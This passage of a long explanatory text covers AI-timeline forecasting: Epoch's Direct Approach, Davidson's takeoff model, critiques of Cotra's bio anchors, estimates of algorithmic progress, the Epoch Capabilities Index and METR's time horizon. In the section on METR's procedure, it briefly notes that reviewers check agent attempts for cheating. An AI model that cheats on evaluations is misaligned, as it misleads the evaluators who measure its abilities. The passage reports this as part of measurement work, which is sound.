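In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the requirement without any reference to brains. Their Direct Approach uses the scaling law that DeepMind fitted when it developed Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and their sum measures how far the model's writing differs statistically from human writing. The smaller that difference, the more text a judge must read to tell the two apart. If a judge would have to read more than a scientific paper's worth of text, the model can presumably write papers as good as a scientist's, and AI that could do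 that cheaply would probably be transformative.

Epoch AI guessed that the judge should need between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (a typical paper has about 5,600), and that people need about 53 times as much text as a statistically perfect judge. If the human judge needs 21,000 tokens, near the middle of the range, a perfect judge needs about 400. Going from even odds to nine to one takes evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2, so each token must supply no more than 2.2 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.0055. With Epoch AI's central values for the constants, the removable error falls to that level at roughly 10^34 FLOP, very close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

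Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound. It is an upper bound because perfectly imitating human experts would be enough for transformative AI but may not be necessary. Developers might find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people's writing word by word. The bound is soft because it depends on guesses about the judge and on a scaling law that was fitted to internet text and may not hold for scientific work.

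A forecast needs a central estimate, so Epoch AI shifted its distribution down toward 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, keeping five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude. In the example, this lowers the requirement from 10^34 to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, a nearly 400-fold reduction based on judgment alone. Epoch AI also assumed much faster progress in methods than Cotra had, based on a computer vision study that found a 2.5-fold gain a year. The median date was 2029, with a 57% probability by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI said these figures were what extrapolation implies, not its researchers' overall view.

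### Davidson's gradual automation

Cotra's model and the Direct Approach both treat transformative AI as something developers either have or lack, and both project investment and research progress from past trends. Neither accounts for AI that can do part of the work and so speeds up the development of AI that can do the rest. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy included this effect in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023).

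In Davidson's model, each cognitive task has its own effective-compute requirement, and AI becomes able to do the task when the largest training run passes that requirement. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 methods, which is more than the middle of Cotra's distribution. AI that could readily do 20% of the tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would take a ten-thousandth as much. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between 20% and 100%.

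As AI meets the requirements for more tasks, it takes over more of the research on chips and training methods, so effective compute grows faster. Companies also invest more because their existing AI is valuable. If effective compute grew steadily at 3.6-fold a year, a ten-thousandfold increase would take about seven years. With the feedback from automation and investment, Davidson's median for takeoff is about three years.

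Takeoff would be much shorter if the hardest tasks needed only 100 times as much effective compute as the first 20%, but nobody has a good way to measure this gap in advance. Feedback also brings the date forward. According to Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), it moves the median from 2053 to 2043.

### Do the anchors matter?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the biological approach was a mistake from the start. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined dialogues with forecasters from Moravec to Open Philanthropy, he notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing them by computation seems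 more reasonable only because people know less about how either turns computation into thought.

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that an estimate based on today's methods is likely to be too high. The compute needed for human-level AI falls as researchers learn more, and they look for the methods that need the least compute. Widening the estimate's range does not help if the range is centered in the wrong place. Cotra's model does include progress in methods, but Yudkowsky doubts that a steady halving of the requirement can represent the effect of new ideas. He argues that the same assumption, applied to the past, would imply that someone with the techniques of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo using only 8 to 16 times as much compute.

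Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied in December 2021 that Cotra's report bounds the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it. He read the report as estimating when developers could afford to reach transformative AI by brute force, without assuming that they would get there with the methods of 2020. If someone found a cheaper method, transformative AI would arrive sooner, but the report would still show that it was unlikely to arrive much later than a certain date. That was useful in 2020, when many people assumed that human-level AI was either imminent or a lifetime away.

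Karnofsky's reply answers the charge that the anchors are irrelevant, since a method that would work sets an upper limit on the compute needed, even if it is inefficient. But the reply makes 2050 harder to defend as a median. If routes that need less compute are likely, the median should be earlier than the date at which brute force becomes affordable. Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply and objected that the estimate might not be a good upper bound either, because researchers who do not know how to build such an AI could waste far more compute than the anchors allow.

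The disagreement continued after events showed that the forecast was probably too late. Alexander argues that the strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the dates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that an economist whose forecast included the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other would not deserve much trust about the middle. Alexander's point holds for the median, but Cotra's own check had shown that the choice of weights made a real difference to the chance of early arrival, which mattered more to Open Philanthropy.

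### How the inputs compare with events

Most of Cotra's inputs could be checked by late 2026. Her model had predicted that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP ($1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar), close to the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 3. Some of this accuracy was luck, because she had overestimated the spending and underestimated how much compute it would buy. With the correction she made in 2022, a run of that size would have cost a little over $100 million. Even so, few people in 2020 expected training runs to become so large so quickly.

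The prediction remained close after that. Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices imply that training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year from 2025. That gives about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP for September 2026, compared with an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra.

Her estimate of progress in methods was much too low, as the yearly growth rates show:

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's estimate |
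|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.3× | 1.35× |
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4× after 2025 | 3.5× |
| Length of the largest runs | not modeled | 1.4× |
| Progress in methods | 1.3–1.4× for most anchors | 3× |

The spending row compares Cotra's rate for the years after 2025 with a measured trend that mostly predates them. That mismatch does not excuse her estimate of progress in methods, which she wrote had received less of her time than any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognizing images had halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow problems with clear benchmarks and that a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once.

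Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research showed that measured progress can vary tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. But Hernandez and Brown's rate would have been too low even without Cotra's adjustment, since a halving every 16 months is only about a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Her limits on progress were also too tight. She allowed the short-horizon anchor a hundredfold improvement and expected that limit to hold until 2100, but progress at 3-fold a year would reach it in a little over four years.

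In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with measurements and projections from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas the figure from Epoch AI's data was 10.7-fold. The medium-horizon requirement is 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that distance in about 20 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 11. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's full model, it gave a date of 2030.

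On this accounting, late 2026 is a little over halfway. Six years of 3-fold annual progress multiply GPT-6 Astra's training compute by about 730, for an effective compute of roughly 7 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is well above the lifetime anchor, but about a hundredth of the short-horizon requirement and between four and five orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon one. The figure is rough because a gain in methods measured on one task or at one scale may not carry over to another.

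Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast would turn out too late, but his reasons for expecting that error have held up less well. He predicted a change of method, but developers kept using large neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce error. They improved these networks faster than Cotra expected, though her model allowed for such improvement. Reasoning models come closest to the change Yudkowsky predicted. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats their use of extra inference compute as a change in the scaling pattern Cotra relied on. Alexander considers it too small to explain much of an error measured in orders of magnitude.

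Other critics had identified this weakness earlier. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist observed that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two numbers, such as the estimate of progress in methods. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that Cotra had entered the most important rates as single values. If she had entered ranges, the model would have given more probability to early dates. Instead, it gave less than 10% to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

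Cotra has continued to shorten her forecast. In a later online discussion, she gave a somewhat weaker milestone roughly a 25% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Those odds are about five times what her 2020 model gave for transformative AI by the same years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still estimates when effective compute will reach a required level, but it derives that level from METR's measurements of the coding tasks that models can complete instead of from the original anchors.

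## How much capability a unit of computation buys

The dates in Cotra's 2020 forecast were too late, mainly because developers learned to get more capability from each FLOP than she expected. That improvement is harder to measure than compute. Measuring it requires knowing how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new model, and almost nobody trains old methods at that scale.

### Effective compute

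In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the gain in effective compute between two models is the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up the weaker one, using the methods of its day, to match the stronger one. As a formula:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier since a reference date

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods that need a ninth of the compute that the methods of two years earlier needed for the same performance. Relative to those earlier methods, the model's effective compute is 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Annual growth factors also multiply, so if training compute grows 5-fold a year and the efficiency of methods grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold.

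In an early calculation, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by a 25-fold improvement in methods over the same years. They called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, partly because the 25-fold figure came from image recognition and many of the largest runs were for other tasks.

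### From AlexNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown measured the improvement in methods by training newer networks only until they matched AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass, so it took 44 times less compute than AlexNet. This means the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, the rate Cotra used as her starting point.

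The result depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. The result also varies by task. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years. The method also leaves out the progress that first made a capability possible, because no earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought they had probably underestimated algorithmic progress.

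Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mostly on published results. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the prediction error on standard test texts. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law in which both error terms shrink over time:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

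As in the Direct Approach, L is the error, N the model's size and D the amount of text. The variable t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants a and b represent better methods, which reduce the error each year for the same N and D. The fit shows how quickly the required model size and amount of text each halve. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add. If the required size halved every 20 months and the required text every 15 months, the required compute would halve every 8.6 months.

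In Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate equals a 2.7-fold improvement a year. Compounded over nine years, the interval runs from about 190-fold to 17-million-fold. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They cautioned that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

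Newer models were also larger, so a statistical fit cannot easily separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold. They looked for the 22,000-fold gain through experiments instead of a statistical fit.

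### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without improvements from the period, such as better ways of adjusting the parameters. Most of these changes saved less than half of the compute. All the tested changes together, including the move to a new network design, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. The total stayed below 100-fold even when they included other studies' estimates for changes they had not tested.

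Much more of the gain appeared in comparisons of designs at different scales. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, even though neither design had changed.

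Extrapolated to typical budgets of 2023, the switch to early transformers is worth a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and text adds a factor of 3.7, and the changes whose benefit does not depend on scale add 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Before rounding, the total is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the two changes that help mainly at large scale.

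This extrapolates far beyond the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them. But the two large changes still account for most of the gain if the transformer's assumed scaling advantage is a quarter smaller or larger.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. METR (2026) cites two analyses of progress on this task since 2019, one by Whitfill and one that Gundlach describes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Both estimate that FLOP efficiency improved only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Such slow progress on a small model is also what one would expect if the largest gains need scale.

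The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a run of any size. If the saving grows with the size of the run, some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas comes from a few old ones that save more as budgets rise. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow from 5-fold to 2-fold a year then cannot assume that a 3-fold annual gain from better methods will continue, because that gain depends partly on compute growth and would probably shrink too. Promising ideas would also be harder to recognize, since some of them look unremarkable in small experiments.

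The choice of reference point can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

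### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks measure what models can do more directly than prediction error does, but individual benchmarks often saturate within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks.

Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's expected score comes from educational testing:

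expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

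A program estimates all these values together by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. This works because models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. If several models do well on an old benchmark and badly on a new one, the new one must be harder, and it can then help to rank later models that were never tested on the old one. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

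Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for the other scores. Under the formula, a gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out.

A single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on a benchmark that uses images, than their overall capability predicted. Training for particular benchmarks can also raise a model's ECI more than it raises the model's general ability.

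### What compute adds to the index

The ECI uses only benchmark scores, so any relationship with training compute has to come from the models themselves. Ho and colleagues looked for one in three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each generation, Meta trained several sizes with the same methods, and capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

C = k × ln F + b

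F is training compute, k is the benefit of adding more of it, and b represents the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168 in the paper's original units, which works out at about 9 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute. (GPT-5 is 0.84 of those units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap that the ECI sets at 20 points.)

Any rise in capability that extra compute does not explain then counts as algorithmic progress. This progress came to 0.297 units a year among the best models, or about 7 ECI points. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The uncertainty ranges from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction a year, because the three generations give different values of k. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a 4-fold reduction, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold one.

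| Estimate | What stays fixed | Halving time of required compute | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Error in predicting text | 8.4 months | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Error in predicting text, from experiments | 11 months | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability across benchmarks | 5 months | 6× |
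| NanoGPT analyses | Error of a small language model | 16–18 months | 1.6–1.7× |

Over six years, these rates compound to gains of about 20-fold to 47,000-fold. The estimates do not necessarily contradict each other. Training that teaches a model to solve problems can raise its benchmark scores without making it better at predicting text, and some changes help large models but do little for small ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, which seems reasonable for large language models.

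This uncertainty carries over to any forecast that relies on effective compute. The earlier comparison with Cotra's anchors multiplied GPT-6 Astra's training compute by about 730 to account for six years of 3-fold annual progress. At 2.1-fold a year, the multiplier would be 86, and the model would fall short of the requirement by almost another order of magnitude.

### The trend and its break

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It reached 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

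Ho and colleagues also found the April 2024 speedup described earlier. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no speedup, it detected one 38% of the time, so a detection is a reason to look further rather than proof that a speedup occurred.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It fitted eight possible curves to earlier data and compared how well each predicted later results. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. An index based on WeirdML showed no speedup. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

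The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. General ability may have improved less. Faster growth in training compute probably doesn't explain the speedup, since training compute had been growing at a fairly steady rate since 2020. The reasoning models introduced a new method and also used much more compute to produce each answer.

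### When compute and capability diverge

GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, although GPT-5 probably used less training compute. If OpenAI's models followed the same relationship between compute and ECI score as the LLaMA models, OpenAI would have needed more than 20 times GPT-4.5's compute to gain those 12 points by scale alone. The exact factor is uncertain because the LLaMA models were smaller and did not reason at length.

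A model can also gain capability from compute that is not included in its own count. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one that has already been trained. Gemma 3 27B, which Google distilled from a larger model, scores 130.8. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which came out eight months earlier and has 15 times as many parameters, scores 129.0. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two are about equally capable. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because the compute used in the final training run explains too little of what these models can do.

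Reasoning models diverge for another reason: part of their computation has moved from training to use, which training compute doesn't include. DeepSeek made its R1 model by adding reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, and the score rose from 133.1 to 139.7 within a month. By the LLaMA relationship, that gain corresponds to about a fivefold increase in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

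Two models from the same month can differ in capability per unit of computation as much as models from different years. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters. Three weeks later, the French company Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters that scored almost the same (111.8, compared with 111.7 for Falcon-180B).

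Among models from one developer, though, compute remains a good guide to capability. Models in a family usually train on similar amounts of text, so the larger ones take more compute. The scores of Alibaba's six Qwen2.5-Coder models rise with each step up in size, from 87.3 for the smallest to 119.2 for the largest. The scores are noisy, as the Llama 2 family shows, where the model with 34 billion parameters scored one point below the one with 13 billion. But the largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 15 points higher.

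Compute is also a good indicator over long periods, when budgets grow so much that a 20-fold difference in methods matters less. Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in text prediction to larger models and more data, and the rest to better algorithms. Compute is least reliable for comparing models from the same period by different developers and for predicting the next year or two, when a single change in method can outweigh the growth in budgets.

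### Looking for faster discovery

If AI is speeding up the search for better methods, the gains might show up in public records of algorithmic progress. The NanoGPT speedrun is a useful record because it resembles a real part of AI research and preserves every improvement. Contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Training time fell much faster than the FLOP trend for the same task, partly because the early contestants were catching up with known research and partly because some changes make the chips run faster without reducing the number of operations.

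METR classified the records with the help of Claude Code. Changes that needed little or moderate insight, such as adopting a new software library, accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. But the contest also produced original research. One early record introduced Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters that developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. Only one of the first 20 records was based on an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of the later ones.

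By April 2026, four records credited an AI system alongside a human. One of these systems, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate. Most recent human records were similar, so the ratings are only weak evidence that AI lacks deep ideas. People outside the teams also don't know how much humans guided the AI systems, how much compute the systems used or how often they failed.

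In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for similar effects in many fields. They asked whether the total number of discoveries, whoever made them, had risen faster since January 2026. AI agents collected the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect some mistakes remain.

The clearest change was in software security. Developers of the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly. Many of the new finds may be less serious, but exploitation can also come months or years after discovery.

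As of August, the evidence that mathematics was accelerating was real but weak. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server had doubled since January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November.

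The seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, which are closest to AI research, showed no clear acceleration. They included the NanoGPT contest, the chess program Stockfish and the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and AI has contributed to none of the measured gains. METR found this puzzling because other researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known result in all five optimization problems they tried.

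Security may have advanced faster because people spent far more money looking for vulnerabilities, or because current models are better at it. Secrecy is another plausible explanation for AI research. Companies have little reason to publish cheaper training methods, and the gains they do announce are hard to place in a trend. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one important calculation in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models. Public contests could therefore show little contribution from AI even if the same models were already speeding up research inside the companies.

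## Tests made of research tasks and the time horizon

Evaluators can give models and human experts the same samples of AI research work and compare the results, instead of looking for AI's effects in public records of discovery.

### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, consists of seven research-engineering tasks. Each begins with a working but weak solution, and the contestant has to improve its score. One task is to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to predict, from small training runs, the best settings for a run too large to try. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They also tested AI agents, which are models with software that lets them write and run code. They scaled the scores so that the starting solution got 0 and a strong solution METR had prepared got 1. The experts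 made some progress in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the strong solution in 24%.

Whether the agents or the experts did better depended on the time limit. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, so they could try many ideas while an expert was still getting to know the code. But the agents were worse at building on what they had learned. Much of their score came from making many short attempts and keeping the best one, which helps less as the time limit grows.

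Models also scored low on other early tests. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past data-science competitions, and when it launched, the best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. In PaperBench (2025), also from OpenAI, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent initially scored 21%.

The room for improvement on a test can disappear within months. *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports how two Anthropic models did on RE-Bench tasks, with each attempt scored as a pass or a fail. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0 and 50% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed every attempt on three of them and 86% on the fourth. Those tasks can no longer show whether a later model is better.

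### How METR calculates a time horizon

When evaluators replace a saturated test with a harder one, the new scores do not continue the old series. METR's time horizon reduces this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, namely how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an estimate.
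2. An AI agent attempts each task several times. A program marks the attempts as successes or failures, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which simplifies to

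chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR found a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A β of 0.6 roughly reproduces its published 80% time horizon:

12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours, or about 70 minutes.

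With the same two values, the curve predicts these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The curve is shallow, so requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the time horizon. Extending the formula to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR publishes no 99% time horizon because the result would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few faulty tasks. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the method, estimates that measuring it properly would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

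A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work unattended for that long. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person, partly because it can often write a program in one go and has less to look up. Giving a model a long list of small jobs doesn't lengthen its time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

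A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original measurement. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those.

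The people METR times are also new to the task. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The 12 hours in the example therefore correspond to fewer hours of work for an experienced employee.

### From one hour to 27

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, when the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around 2030. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR's chart of the trend spread among researchers and businesspeople, and quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

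METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but recent growth looked faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
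| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row of version 1.1 uses the original measurements for the oldest models, which METR did not test again. In the later rows, the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty. But the change of tasks explains only part of the faster trend, because even on the original tasks, growth since 2024 was much faster than the long-run average.

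The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated from the new figures that growth was about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending.

The estimates for individual models have wide margins of error:

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
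| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The figures through Opus 4.5 come from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

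Opus 4.6 has such a wide interval because it succeeded on most of the long tasks, and none of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. With few failures on long tasks, it is hard to estimate where the curve would cross 50%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The rapid growth surprised forecasters who worked closely with the data. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 made her forecast look much too conservative within weeks, though she did not take the exact number literally.

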